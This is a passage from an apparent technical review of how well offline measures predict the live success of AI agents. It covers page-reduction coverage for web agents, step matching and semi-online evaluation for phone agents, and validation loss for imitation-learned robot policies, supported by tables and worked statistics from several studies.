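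To look for such improvements, a builder needs steps from failed runs, which the instances used to measure coverage don't include. For each step, the builder can delete the element that the policy model wrongly chose and call the model again. If the model then often chooses correctly, shorter pages may help in ways that coverage doesn't measure.

### Summaries and altered text

Coverage only works for methods that select parts of a page. Enomoto and colleagues say that it can't evaluate summaries, and that it would give the same score to two methods that keep the same elements but present them differently. A summary might give the necessary information, such as that the day comes first in the date format, without containing any of the original entries. Another might include the right menu but omit the identifier the agent needs to operate it.

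*Skip the Compressor* (Yang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) measured how much altering the input text hurts a coding agent's performance. The study tested GPT-5.6 on 300 software issues, with source code selected or shortened in different ways to about the same length. File recall is the share of files changed by the developers' fix that appear at least partly in the model's input.

| Source code shown | File recall | Lines left unchanged | Fixes that could be applied | Issues resolved |
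|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files chosen by the model, whole | 79.0% | 100% | 98.0% | 43.7% |
| LLMLingua-2, which deletes words and symbols | 78.3% | 17.5% | 70.7% | 30.0% |
| SWE-Pruner, which deletes lines | 77.4% | 91.7% | 93.0% | 41.7% |
| BM25, whole files | 49.8% | 100% | 95.7% | 34.3% |
| Dense retrieval, pieces of files | 57.9% | 100% | 78.3% | 22.7% |
| The files the developers changed | 97.0% | 100% | 97.7% | 49.3% |
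| None | 0% | – | 42.0% | 8.7% |

LLMLingua-2 has almost the same file recall as showing whole files, but the share of issues the model resolved was 13.7 points lower. In one issue, error messages lacked the letter f that tells Python to insert values into a string. LLMLingua-2 deleted that letter elsewhere in the file, and the model tried to change a line that didn't exist. Deleting a fifth of the tokens from every line of the whole-file version reduced success by about as much as the compressors did.

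In the published figures, file recall and issues resolved have a Pearson's r of 0.57 across the nine methods in the full comparison. Excluding LLMLingua-2 raises r to 0.76. With Claude Opus 5 as the model, r is 0.54 and the penalty for LLMLingua-2 is smaller, at 6.3 points, so the effect of altered text depends on the model used.

File recall also counts a file as retrieved when only a fragment of it was. This may be one reason dense retrieval has higher recall than BM25 retrieval of whole files but leads to far fewer resolved issues. Recall is also not strictly necessary, since GPT-5.6 resolved 8.7% of the issues with no source code.

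The share of lines left unchanged is a good extra check because it requires only a text comparison. On web pages, the equivalent is to search the rewritten page for the exact identifiers and values in the recorded action. This search shows whether the agent could carry out the action, but not whether it could tell that the action was the right one to take.

An evaluator can check whether a rewritten version keeps the original's meaning by having a model answer the same questions from each. Sam-Bodden did this with 15 pieces of code and three questions about how each one behaves. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 27 of the 45 questions correctly from the source code but only four from a summary. The result was the same whether a leading model or a much smaller one had written the summary. The summaries were about a seventh as long as the code, so longer ones might do better.

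In his main test, Sam-Bodden took his questions from the code's test files, and the source code scored 60%. When he took them from the text being evaluated, the source code got a perfect score. For web pages, an evaluator could similarly base questions on the next recorded actions, for example by asking which element opens the date format menu. Each question takes one model call and no browser.

### Layout, order and screenshots

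An entry records an element's tag, text or attribute, but not its position, so a reduction method could move a price from one product's row to another and still keep every entry. Coverage would also stay the same if the HTML were written with indentation instead of tags, but when Enomoto and colleagues made that change, Gemini 2.5 Flash's task success rate fell from 56.7% to 48.2% and gpt-oss-20b's from 27.6% to 14.8%.

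Layout also affects whether a click works. The HTML in *Read More, Think More* included each element's z-index, a number that determines which of two overlapping elements is on top. With this HTML, agents less often tried to click an element that another one covered. Enomoto and colleagues think that strong models used the z-index to avoid such clicks, but they didn't test this by removing the z-index. A screenshot also shows the layout, but adding one to the accessibility tree raised GPT-5.1's success by only 3.9 points, compared with 17.5 for switching to HTML. Layout is therefore unlikely to explain all of HTML's advantage.

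A program can check for damage to the page's structure by counting how many of the remaining elements keep their original parent and order. To test whether format matters to a particular policy model, an evaluator can show the model the same shortened page in two formats and count how often its action changes.

Coverage is even less informative about agents that read only screenshots, as five of the six agents tested by Chung and colleagues do. An element can be in the HTML but missing from the screenshot because it is below the visible part of the page or behind a pop-up window. A screenshot also never contains the class attribute that mattered in the filter-incident-list task, although it may show the styling that the attribute controls. Reducing a screenshot means cropping it or lowering its resolution, and neither deletes entries.

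As a substitute, a program can get the rectangle that each element occupies from the browser and check whether the target and the text that explains it are inside the cropped image and not covered by anything else. Text-recognition software can then check whether the words are still readable at the lower resolution.

### Information from earlier pages

Coverage scores each page separately, but agents often need information they read several steps earlier. Suppose an agent sees a request number on a list page, clicks "New", and types the number into a form two pages later. On the list page, the agent would report the button as relevant to its action, but probably not the number. A reduction method could then delete the number without lowering its coverage score.

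Giving agents their earlier pages helps in some cases. When Enomoto and colleagues added the accessibility trees of the previous four steps, the success rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash with a small thinking budget rose from 28.5% to 39.4%, while that of GPT-5.1 at high effort rose only from 55.8% to 58.8%. Agents with this history also repeated the same action less often, so the benefit may come partly from keeping track of their progress rather than from the facts on the earlier pages.

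An agent can also lose information after reading it. *ContextBench* asks each coding agent to list the code it considers essential before it submits a fix, and compares this list with the code the agent had looked at. The resulting measure of lost information is 0.18 for GPT-5 and 0.20 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 0.43 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.44 for Devstral 2. An agent may use code that it doesn't list, so these figures could overstate the loss.

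The simplest check is to search the earlier pages for every value the agent typed or selected in a recorded run. If a value isn't in the task description or on the current page, the reduction method should keep it on the page where the agent first saw it. This check requires no model calls, but it misses information the agent used without copying, such as the price of a product it decided against.

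The deletion tests are also limited because they remove entries from only one page, while a real reduction method shortens every page. The agent can therefore sometimes recover by finding the missing information on a later page. An evaluator can test how much this matters by repeating some of the deletion tests with all the later pages shortened too, but this requires the live website.

### Agents that had everything they needed

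Even with the full page, which has perfect coverage, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B failed about half of its WorkArena runs and got only 14.4% of WebLINX steps right. Coding agents have similar trouble. When Yang, Chatterjee and colleagues showed GPT-5.6 exactly the files the developers had changed, it resolved fewer than half of the issues.

Chung and colleagues distinguish this kind of failure from a failure to find information. In one task, an agent must find a colleague's message and react with a fire emoji. Fara-7B never found the message, while GUI-Owl-1.5-8B found it but added the wrong emoji. Both runs failed, but only Fara-7B lacked the information it needed.

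To measure the difference, the researchers list the facts that could help with each task, such as a product's seller or delivery terms. Information coverage is the share of these facts that the agent has seen by the time it takes its final action. A program can calculate this share from the websites' records, but unlike element coverage, it requires running the agent.

| Agent | Information coverage | Found the target | Finished after finding it | Overall success |
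|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B | 76.4% | 47.3% | 75.0% | 35.7% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 79.5% | 43.3% | 78.6% | 34.4% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 80.3% | 49.2% | 73.9% | 37.1% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 89.1% | 66.3% | 86.7% | 58.2% |
| OpenAI's agent (GPT-5.4) | 96.8% | 89.4% | 92.4% | 82.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3% | 91.0% | 93.7% | 85.3% |

Across the six agents, information coverage and success have a Pearson correlation of 0.98. This mostly reflects the large gap between strong and weak agents, since the strong ones are better at both finding information and using it. Coverage can still be much higher than the success rate, as with Fara-7B, which saw 76.4% of the useful facts and completed 35.7% of the tasks. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B saw more of the facts than Fara-7B but found the target less often, so seeing the facts was not enough to pick out the right item.

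The list of facts also deliberately includes more than an agent needs to succeed. On 226 of the 1,800 tasks, the first page already shows everything on the list, so the measure can't distinguish between agents there.

An evaluator can find out how much the policy model contributes to failures by calling it once on each full stored page. This would take 59 calls on WorkArena. If the model acts wrongly on many of the pages, better reduction won't fix those failures. The test would probably overestimate the model's accuracy, because the stored pages come from steps at which another model succeeded.

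### Counting new observations

Some measures count everything new that an agent sees, without asking whether the task requires it. Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, define coverage as the share of an agent's steps that lead to an observation it hasn't yet seen in that run:

P = (D − 1) / T

where D is the number of different observations and T the number of steps. An agent that sees 11 different observations in 50 steps has a coverage of 0.2.

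Like a single-entry failure set, this measure can show that a run failed. If every successful run of T steps includes at least m different observations, then any T-step run with P below (m − 1)/T must have failed. A failed run with a higher score didn't necessarily come close to succeeding, because the agent may have explored the wrong rooms.

The researchers tested this in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, with a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. They selected 229 groups of eight attempts at the same task in which all eight had failed but some had made more progress than others. Within these groups, the average Spearman correlation between coverage and progress was 0.176 (95% interval: 0.094 to 0.252). After they controlled for how often the observation changed and how many different actions the agent took, the correlation fell to 0.052 (−0.032 to 0.136).

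They also took the highest- and lowest-coverage attempts from 246 groups and let the agent continue each for 25 more steps. It completed the task in 11 of the high-coverage attempts and eight of the low-coverage ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These results come from one small model, and more than half of the 229 groups involve the same type of task. The results don't rule out a modest relationship, but they give no reason to use this kind of coverage to judge which failed run was better.

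Coverage may still be useful in training. With one common training method, rewarding new observations only when all eight attempts at a task had failed raised ALFWorld success from 72.8% to 74.5%, while always rewarding them lowered it to 68.3%. The 1.7-point gain is smaller than the variation between training runs, but the gains with two other training methods were larger.

Even deciding what counts as new can be difficult. For text, the measure compares observations exactly, so a trivial change in wording counts as a new observation. For images, it converts the pixel values to a string, and two different screenshots can produce the same string. Comparing a sample of observations by hand would reveal both errors. A simpler count is also a useful comparison. In the ALFWorld test, the number of different actions had a correlation of 0.128 with progress, so counting new observations added little.

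## Scoring whole agents on recorded steps

Coverage scores can't compare whole agents, so researchers mostly use step matching instead. They show the agent each page or screen of a recorded task and count how often its next action matches the recorded one. This requires one model call per step but no live website or phone. Step matching sometimes ranks a weak agent far above a strong one. Researchers have proposed fixes but tested them on very few models.

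### What counts as a match

If the records contain N steps, aₜ is the agent's action at step t and aₜ* is the recorded action, then

step matching = |{t : aₜ = aₜ*}| / N

Two clicks rarely land on the same pixel, so evaluators need rules for when actions match. In *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, a click matches if it lands inside the target's rectangle, a scroll if it goes in the right direction, and typed text if it is identical. A looser score, type match, requires only the right kind of action.

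Scores from different papers are hard to compare, even on the same benchmark. On GUI Odyssey, a collection of recorded phone tasks that involve several apps, *UI-S1* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) lists step matching scores of 87.0% for the agent UI-TARS-7B and 75.0% for AgentCPM-GUI-8B. In the *Scaling* study, AgentCPM-GUI-8B scores 74.8%, ahead of two versions of UI-TARS-7B that score between 68% and 69%.

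Evaluators can also calculate offline task success, the share of recorded tasks in which the agent matches every recorded action. This magnifies small differences in agents' step scores. *UItron* (Zeng, Huang et al., 2025) tested agents on 109 recorded tasks in Chinese phone apps, averaging five steps each. UI-TARS-1.5-7B matched 77.4% of the steps and UItron-72B matched 84.1%, but their offline task success was 29.3% and 47.4%. Raising the step scores to the fifth power gives 28% and 42%, so compounding over five steps explains most of the wider gap.

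One basic fault of step matching is that it gives credit for only one action at each step, although several may be valid. In a phone task to search for hotels in London, the recorded action at one step is to scroll through the results. GUI-Owl-7B, given this step several times, scrolled in one attempt and pressed Enter to repeat the search in another. Pressing Enter would probably have done no harm, but only scrolling counted as a match.

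The other fault is that the agent's actions don't affect which page it sees next. After a wrong click, the evaluator still shows it the next recorded page, so the agent never sees the error page that its click would have opened. It may also have to act on pages it would never have visited, such as a menu it would have bypassed by using the search box.

### The same agents offline and online

Sager and colleagues mention a web agent that succeeded on 12% of tasks offline and 36% online. The agent is probably SeeAct, which Zheng and colleagues built around GPT-4V, although they published slightly different figures (12.2% and 37.8%). They compared four systems on 90 Mind2Web tasks, both on the recorded pages and on live websites, where a person judged whether each task was complete.

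| System | Steps matched | Offline success, no errors | Offline success, one error allowed | Online success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct, with a person locating the elements | 63.0% | 13.3% | 27.8% | 51.1% |
| SeeAct | 36.5% | 3.3% | 12.2% | 37.8% |
| GPT-4, text only | 29.7% | 1.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% |
| FLAN-T5-XL, trained on Mind2Web | 44.5% | 4.4% | 24.4% | 8.9% |

The percentages of steps matched are averages over Mind2Web's three test sets, with smaller samples for GPT-4 and the human-assisted system. SeeAct's offline success rate of 12.2% allows one wrong action per task. With no errors allowed, the rate was 3.3%, less than a tenth of SeeAct's online success rate.

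Strict offline success underestimated every agent, but by different amounts, which can distort rankings. FLAN-T5-XL's online success was only twice its strict offline success, while SeeAct's was 11 times its own. Among the three fully automatic agents, FLAN-T5-XL had the best step matching score and the worst online success. Choosing it over SeeAct would have lowered online success by 28.9 percentage points. It was the only one of the three trained on Mind2Web's recorded actions. That training may have taught it to make the same choices as the people in the recordings without making it much better at completing tasks.

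Sager and colleagues describe offline task success as a lower bound on the true success rate, because an agent that matches every recorded step should also complete the live task. This holds only if the score requires every step to match and the website hasn't changed since the recording. With one error allowed, FLAN-T5-XL's offline success was 24.4%, almost three times its online success. The offline evaluator puts the agent back on the recorded path after its mistake, while on a live website the agent has to recover on its own.

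The gaps in the phone study were smaller. Zeng and colleagues ran three agents on 86 of the study's tasks using real Android devices, after excluding tasks with problems such as failed logins.

| Agent | Steps matched | Offline success | Online success |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 77.4% | 29.3% | 38.9% |
| UItron-7B | 82.7% | 40.5% | 44.4% |
| UItron-72B | 84.1% | 47.4% | 54.1% |

They attribute the higher online scores to agents correcting their mistakes. Agents probably also succeed by valid routes other than the recorded one, and errors by GPT-4o, which judged the online runs, could contribute too. All the measures rank the three agents in the same order, but this is weak evidence because a random ranking of three agents has a one in six chance of matching that order.

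### A lower bound on success

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, derive a formula that relates step matching to online success and includes both of its faults. If J is the probability that the agent completes a task, then

J ≥ 1 − H × C × (1 − M − η)

The terms on the right are:

- H, the horizon, is the maximum number of steps in a task.
- M, the match rate, is the average probability that the agent chooses the recorded action in a recorded state.
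- η is the average probability that it chooses a different action that is also valid. Step matching gives no credit for these actions.
- C, the state mismatch, compares how often the agent reaches a state with how often that state occurs in the records. It is the largest such ratio over all states and steps.

Averaged over the recorded states, the agent's probability of taking an invalid action is 1 − M − η. In the states it reaches on its own, this probability can be up to C times as high. Over H steps, the probability of at least one invalid action is therefore at most H × C × (1 − M − η). The agent succeeds if it never takes an invalid action.

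The argument requires three assumptions, one of which is that the recorded action is always valid. But recordings contain mistakes, such as clicks stored with the wrong coordinates. Yang, Wu and colleagues started with 170,000 recorded steps and kept 81,000 after automatic checks for such problems. The checks also remove correct but unusual actions, so not all of the discarded steps were wrong.

Another assumption is that an agent taking only valid actions will finish within H steps. This rules out agents that run out of steps after harmless detours.

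The least realistic assumption is that the records contain every state the agent can reach. Pressing Enter and clicking a "Search" button may lead to the same page, but choosing a different menu may lead to a page that nobody recorded. The actions counted in η therefore often break this assumption.

C is at least 1, and it is usually much larger as Yang, Wu and colleagues define it. An agent always starts a ten-step task on the first page, but if every step has its own page, the first page makes up only a tenth of the task's records, so C is at least 10. The bound remains valid if C instead compares the records with the agent's average over all ten steps, and C is then 1 for an agent that visits each page as often as the recorded users did.

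Two invented agents with H = 10 and C = 1 show how much η matters.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Match rate, M | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Other valid actions, η | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Invalid actions, 1 − M − η | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Lower bound on success | 1 − 10 × 0.08 = 0.2 | 1 − 10 × 0.02 = 0.8 |

A scores 10 points higher than B on step matching but makes four times as many real mistakes. If mistakes were independent and any one of them made the task fail, A would complete 43% of its tasks (0.92¹⁰) and B 82% (0.98¹⁰).

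The bounds alone don't prove that B is better, because an agent can do much better than its lower bound. Suppose A misunderstands 8% of the tasks and gets every step of those wrong, but makes no mistakes on the rest. It would succeed on 92% of the tasks. If B never made more than one mistake per task, its mistakes would ruin 20% of its tasks and it would succeed on 80%. Both results are consistent with the bounds, and A's is higher. To prove that B was better, an evaluator would also need an upper bound on A's success rate that was below 80%.

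Training can also move the match rate and success in opposite directions. Yang, Wu and colleagues give an example in which the match rate rises from 0.2 to 0.4 while success falls from 0.9 to 0.5. This can happen in a one-step task if the agent at first chooses the recorded action 20% of the time, another valid action 70% and an invalid action 10%. After training, it chooses the recorded action 40% of the time, the other valid action 10% and an invalid action 50%.

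M is easy to measure, but η requires someone to judge the mismatches. An evaluator could have people check a random sample of each agent's mismatches. In the example, they would find that 20% of A's mismatches and 90% of B's were valid, showing that step matching had been unfair to B. These checks wouldn't measure C, which depends on where the agents go on their own.

In experiments, Yang, Wu and colleagues found that step matching only weakly predicts online success when agents learn from a reward for each match. It predicted success better when they penalised an agent for moving too far from its starting behaviour. They measured this change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which quantifies the difference between two probability distributions. The penalty limits both C and η. If the divergence is at most ε in every state, and the rarest state makes up a share ρ of the records,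 then C can increase by at most H√(2ε)/ρ.

This limit explains why the penalty should help, but it is far too loose to guarantee that it will, so the case for the penalty depends on the experiments. The researchers trained on 40,000 steps. If each step had a different state, ρ would be 1/40,000, and with H = 10 and ε = 0.01, the limit would allow C to increase by about 57,000.

Gains can also differ between online benchmarks. With the full training method, the 4B model gained 15.6 points on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 phone tasks in a live environment, and the 8B model gained 12.2. On Online Mind2Web, the 4B model gained 4.0 points and the 8B model 8.7. No single offline score could predict both results, so anyone claiming that a proxy tracks online success should specify the benchmark.

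### Replaying a task with the agent's own history

In ordinary step matching, the evaluator fills the agent's history with recorded actions. An agent working on its own instead sees what it wrote at earlier steps, including its reasoning. Semi-online evaluation reproduces this without a live environment. Lu, Ye and colleagues apply it to AndroidControl, a collection of recorded phone tasks, as follows:

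1. Give the agent the task and the first recorded screenshot.
2. Have it write its reasoning and choose an action.
3. If the action matches the recorded one, add the agent's own reasoning and action to its history and show it the next recorded screenshot.
4. Stop at the first mismatch, or when the recorded task is complete.

If task i has tᵢ steps and the agent matches sᵢ of them before stopping, its progress on that task is sᵢ/tᵢ. The researchers report average progress and semi-online success, which is the share of tasks on which the agent matches every step (sᵢ = tᵢ). Suppose an agent matches the first three steps of a five-step task, misses the fourth and would match the fifth. Its step-matching score is 80%, but under semi-online evaluation its progress is 60% and the task doesn't count as a success.

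The method still runs the model at every step until it stops. Stopping early saves model calls, but the steps of a task can't run in parallel as they can in step matching, because each step depends on what the agent wrote before.

Semi-online evaluation still penalizes valid alternative actions. If the agent presses Enter where the recorded user clicked "Search", the replay ends and the agent loses credit for all the remaining steps. The agent also never sees the consequences of a mistake.

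Lu, Ye and colleagues compared semi-online success with success on AndroidWorld. They report R² (the square of Pearson's r), the share of the variation in success rates that a straight line accounts for. R² was 0.934 for semi-online evaluation, compared with 0.470 for step matching on AndroidControl and 0.398 for step matching on GUI Odyssey.

They attribute the improvement to keeping the agent's own outputs in its history. But the replay stops at the first mismatch, so every earlier action in that history matches the recorded one, and mainly the reasoning differs. Some of the improvement may come from requiring an unbroken series of matches, which offline task success also requires. Reporting offline task success for the same models would show how much the history adds.

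### Which models entered the fit

Lu, Ye and colleagues don't say which models they used to calculate the three R² values, but six rows of their results reproduce all three values. Three other models have every score needed for the comparison, and a fourth, Qwen2.5VL-32B, lacks only the step matching score.

| Model | In the fit | Step matching | Semi-online success | AndroidWorld success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
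| UI-S1-7B | yes | 68.2% | 16.3% | 34.0% |
| UI-TARS-7B | yes | 72.5% | 14.0% | 33.0% |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | yes | 69.2% | 10.6% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5VL-7B, offline reinforcement learning | yes | 59.0% | 10.5% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5VL-7B | yes | 52.7% | 9.1% | 14.9% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | yes | 29.8% | 8.6% | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5VL-7B, semi-online learning only | no | 66.8% | 16.0% | 30.4% |
| Qwen2.5VL-7B, supervised training | no | 56.1% | 9.3% | 21.7% |
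| OS-Genesis-7B | no | 44.4% | 3.0% | 17.4% |
| Qwen2.5VL-32B | no | – | 10.2% | 31.5% |

Semi-online success ranks the six models in the fit in the same order as AndroidWorld does. The models form two groups, four scoring between 12.1% and 16.4% on AndroidWorld and two scoring 33% and 34%. A success rate of 15% on 116 tasks has a standard error of about 3.3 points, so the order within the lower group is close to random. The high R² mostly means that semi-online success separates the two groups.

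Step matching ranks AgentCPM-GUI-8B slightly above UI-S1-7B, which completed twice as many tasks. This is its most serious ranking error among the six.

The advantage of semi-online evaluation shrinks when the fit includes all nine models with complete scores. R² is then 0.60 for semi-online success and 0.50 for step matching, and Spearman's ρ is 0.73 and 0.67, respectively. OS-Genesis-7B causes most of the change. Without it, the R² values are 0.84 and 0.49. Semi-online evaluation also underrates Qwen2.5VL-32B, which scores below AgentCPM-GUI-8B but completed almost twice as many AndroidWorld tasks. Adding Qwen2.5VL-32B to the original six models lowers the semi-online R² from 0.934 to 0.64. A larger general-purpose model may take valid routes that differ from the recordings or recover better from mistakes.

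These comparisons can depend on which reported result is used, as with AgentCPM-GUI-8B and Qwen2.5VL-7B. AgentCPM-GUI-8B scores higher on step matching, 69.2% to 52.7%, and has an AndroidWorld success rate of 16.4%. Lu, Ye and colleagues list two AndroidWorld success rates for Qwen2.5VL-7B: 22.0%, and 14.9% with their own prompt. Step matching ranks the two agents in the same order as AndroidWorld only if the 14.9% figure is used, as it is in the fit.

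Semi-online evaluation doesn't clearly separate the two models either. In the results reported with the 22.0% figure, Qwen2.5VL-7B is behind on semi-online success (9.8% versus 10.6%) and barely ahead on progress (17.4% versus 17.1%).

Semi-online evaluation has better support as a way to compare versions of a single model. Lu, Ye and colleagues trained 30 versions of Qwen2.5VL-7B with different amounts of data and different ways of continuing after a mismatch. Across these versions, the average of progress and semi-online success correlated with AndroidWorld success (Pearson's r = 0.87, R² = 0.76). There were exceptions, such as two versions that scored 22.3 and 22.6 but completed 30.0% and 24.0% of the AndroidWorld tasks. The researchers don't report step matching scores for these versions, so it is unclear whether that simpler measure would have predicted success as well.

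### A second test with six models

The *Scaling* study, published in May 2026, tests a different kind of semi-online evaluation. When the agent's action doesn't match the recorded one, the evaluator puts the recorded action in the agent's history and continues. Every step therefore gets a score, as in ordinary step matching. The two methods differ only in the history, which makes this a cleaner test of whether the agent's own history matters.

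The study compares both scores, averaged over five collections of recorded phone tasks, with success on AndroidWorld. Ranks are in brackets.

| Model | AndroidWorld success | Semi-online step matching | Ordinary step matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-32B | 67.0% (1) | 71.66% (2) | 70.95% (2) |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 66.4% (2) | 67.37% (3) | 65.49% (3) |
| UI-Venus-Navi-72B | 65.9% (3) | 76.16% (1) | 74.09% (1) |
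| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 52.0% (4) | 57.66% (5) | 54.52% (6) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 47.6% (5) | 62.84% (4) | 60.39% (4) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct | 13.0% (6) | 55.93% (6) | 56.68% (5) |

R² is 0.624 for semi-online step matching and 0.482 for the ordinary kind. Both Spearman correlations are easy to calculate from the ranks. For the semi-online score, the squared rank differences from top to bottom are 1, 1, 4, 1, 1 and 0, which add up to 8:

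ρ = 1 − 6 × 8 / (6 × 35) = 1 − 48/210 = 0.771

For ordinary step matching they are 1, 1, 4, 4, 1 and 1, which add up to 12:

ρ = 1 − 6 × 12 / (6 × 35) = 1 − 72/210 = 0.657

The two scores rank the models identically except that Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking and Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct trade places, which accounts for the whole difference between the ρ values of 0.771 and 0.657. Of the 720 possible rankings of six models, 37 (5.1%) would give a ρ of at least 0.771 and 63 (8.8%) would give at least 0.657. Neither correlation is clearly better than chance by the usual 5% threshold, and neither is clearly better than the other. Approximate 95% intervals for Pearson's r run from −0.06 to 0.98 for the semi-online score and from −0.27 to 0.96 for ordinary step matching.

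Spearman's ρ also gives too much weight to the top three models, which are only 1.1 points apart on AndroidWorld. In the semi-online calculation, the squared rank differences sum to 8, and these three models contribute 6 of that total.

The pair that the two scores rank in opposite orders matters much more, because its models are 39 points apart on AndroidWorld. Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which weights ranking mistakes by the difference in success, is 1.9 points for the semi-online score and 14.2 for ordinary step matching. A developer who picked the top-scoring model would lose 1.1 points of success with either score. The semi-online score does much better on MMRV, but it ranks the 39-point pair correctly by a margin of only 1.7 points, and a slightly different set of recorded tasks could reverse that order.

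Ordinary step matching may be especially unfair to models that reason at length before acting, such as Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking. The study found that reasoning makes models choose a wider range of actions when they attempt the same step repeatedly. Models that reasoned matched the recorded action less often on the first attempt, but more often within eight attempts. Some of the extra actions may be valid alternatives and others mistakes, but matching can't distinguish them.

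The researchers describe semi-online evaluation as a step-level approximation that doesn't replace online evaluation. A convincing comparison would need many more models, including several of similar strength, with all scores reported for each.

### When the right element is always on the list

Step matching can also hide the failures that coverage and target-element recall measure. Many web agents choose from a list of elements that a filter has selected. Some evaluators build this list themselves and always include the right element, so the filter's mistakes don't affect the score.

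*Why Generate a Click?* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses such a protocol to test a faster way for agents to choose actions. The agents normally write each action as text. The researchers added small classifiers that pick the action directly from the model's internal state, so the model writes it only when the classifiers' confidence is low.

For each recorded Mind2Web step, they crop the page to a 1,280 by 1,000 pixel window that contains the right element, so the agent never has to scroll to find it. They then number up to 64 elements for the agent to choose from, including the right one, any equally acceptable ones and a random selection of others. The right element is therefore always available, whereas a real filter might remove it. The random alternatives are probably also easier to reject than those a real filter would keep, because a filter tends to keep elements that resemble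 the target.

The 8B model, writing its actions as text, succeeded on 48.0% of the 6,046 steps in the main test. The test excludes another 372 steps on which the researchers couldn't show the right element. Counting those as failures, as Gan and colleagues do in a separate comparison, would lower the result to 45.2%.

Even the lower figure doesn't include the errors of a real filter. MindAct's filter kept the target on 88.9% of steps for new tasks on familiar websites. If the 8B model succeeded on 48.0% of the steps where such a filter kept the target, its overall success would be about 0.889 × 48.0% = 42.7%. With a filter that kept only 70% of targets, it would be 33.6%. The protocol would give 48.0% for either filter, so a developer couldn't use it to choose between them or to notice that one was broken.

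Zheng and colleagues tested SeeAct more realistically. SeeAct chose from the 50 elements that MindAct's filter ranked highest and could answer "none" if the right one was missing. The filter's mistakes therefore lowered SeeAct's score. It succeeded on 40.2% of the steps in Mind2Web's test of new tasks on familiar websites. Gan and colleagues report 46.2% for their 4B model on the same test. Some of that six-point difference may come from the protocol rather than the agent.

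Guaranteeing that the target is in the list is reasonable when a researcher wants to measure only how well an agent chooses among visible elements. This isolates one step, much as the coverage study changed only the reduction method. Gan and colleagues compare their classifiers with the same model writing its actions as text, and the comparison is fair because both use identical lists. But it doesn't show how either approach will perform on a live website.

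Their online results differ too little to settle that question. Letting the classifiers act whenever they were at least 50% confident raised the 4B model's success on unfamiliar Mind2Web websites from 40.9% to 44.0%. On 174 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark that uses working copies of websites, it raised success from 12.5% to 13.8%, a difference of about two tasks. All the gain on WebArena came from 47 tasks that closely resembled training tasks. On the other 127, success fell from 4.2% to 3.4%.

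An evaluator can keep the protocol and still detect coverage failures by running the agent's real filter and cropping on the same recorded steps. The evaluator can then report the share of steps on which the target remains after filtering and cropping, the agent's accuracy on those steps, and its success over all steps. Checking whether the target remains requires no calls to the policy model.

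## Offline scores and success on real robots

Trials on real robots are slow because someone has to watch each one and put the objects back by hand, which can take minutes, and a laboratory with one robot can't run trials in parallel. Researchers therefore often rely on an offline proxy, validation loss, which they compute on recorded demonstrations left out of training. It predicts success poorly, and recent experiments on real robots help explain why.

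### Choosing checkpoints by validation loss

The robots discussed here learn mostly by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task many times while a computer records the camera images, joint positions and commands. The policy, the model that controls the robot, then learns to predict the commands from the images and positions. In the simplest case, the loss measures how far the predicted commands are from the recorded ones. Validation loss is the same measure on demonstrations the policy was not trained on. Like step matching, it tests the policy only in states that the demonstrator reached.

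In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) reported early evidence that a policy with low validation loss can still fail at its task. They worked in simulation, where they could run each checkpoint (a saved version of a policy) 50 times. On a task that required placing a square nut on a rod, the best checkpoint succeeded 80.7% of the time, while the one with the lowest validation loss succeeded 2.7% of the time. On a task in which two arms hand over a hammer, the figures were 64.0% and 0.7%.

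Picking the best of about 40 checkpoints favours those that scored well by luck. But with 50 trials, the standard error at that success rate is only about 6 percentage points, so luck can't explain such gaps. Validation loss was lowest early in training, while the success rate kept rising long afterwards.

### Four policy types on one robot arm

Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, tested newer policies on a real robot, an SO-101 arm that costs a few hundred dollars. The arm had to pick up a green ball, ignore two red ones and drop the green ball in a basket. Cowling trained four types of policy on 12, 25, 50, 100 or 200 demonstrations and kept another 25 for validation:

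- ACT learns the task from scratch and predicts a sequence of movements directly.
- Diffusion Policy also learns from scratch, but it starts with random numbers and gradually refines them into movements.
- SmolVLA and π0.5 start from models trained on data from many robots, and they read a written instruction as well as the camera images.

The comparison covers 82 checkpoints and 930 trials, with ten trials for most checkpoints. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026), a companion paper, describes the protocol. A trial lasts up to 30 seconds and resetting the balls takes 20 seconds, so ten trials take about eight minutes. The success rate from ten trials has a standard error of about 15 points. When Cowling tested the same checkpoint twice, the two results differed by an average of two successes in ten. Lowering the standard error to 5 points would take about 100 trials, or nearly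 an hour and a half per checkpoint.

The four types have different losses, so Cowling also calculated action error, the average distance between the predicted and recorded joint commands:

action error = (1 / (N × H × J)) × Σ |predicted − recorded|

N is the number of recorded frames, J is the number of joints (six), and H is the number of future steps the robot would carry out before predicting again. The sum runs over all frames, steps and joints.

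Loss and action error can move in opposite directions. For Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA, the loss measures how well the model corrects a recorded movement after noise has been added to it, averaged over many noise levels. During training, their validation loss rose to between two and five times its initial value, while action error stayed about level or fell by up to 29%. Cowling attributes this to the models increasingly pulling noisy movements towards ones they have already seen, which makes many of the individual corrections worse on new demonstrations but improves the final movement. Stopping at the lowest validation loss would have ended each of these runs after a tenth of its planned length.

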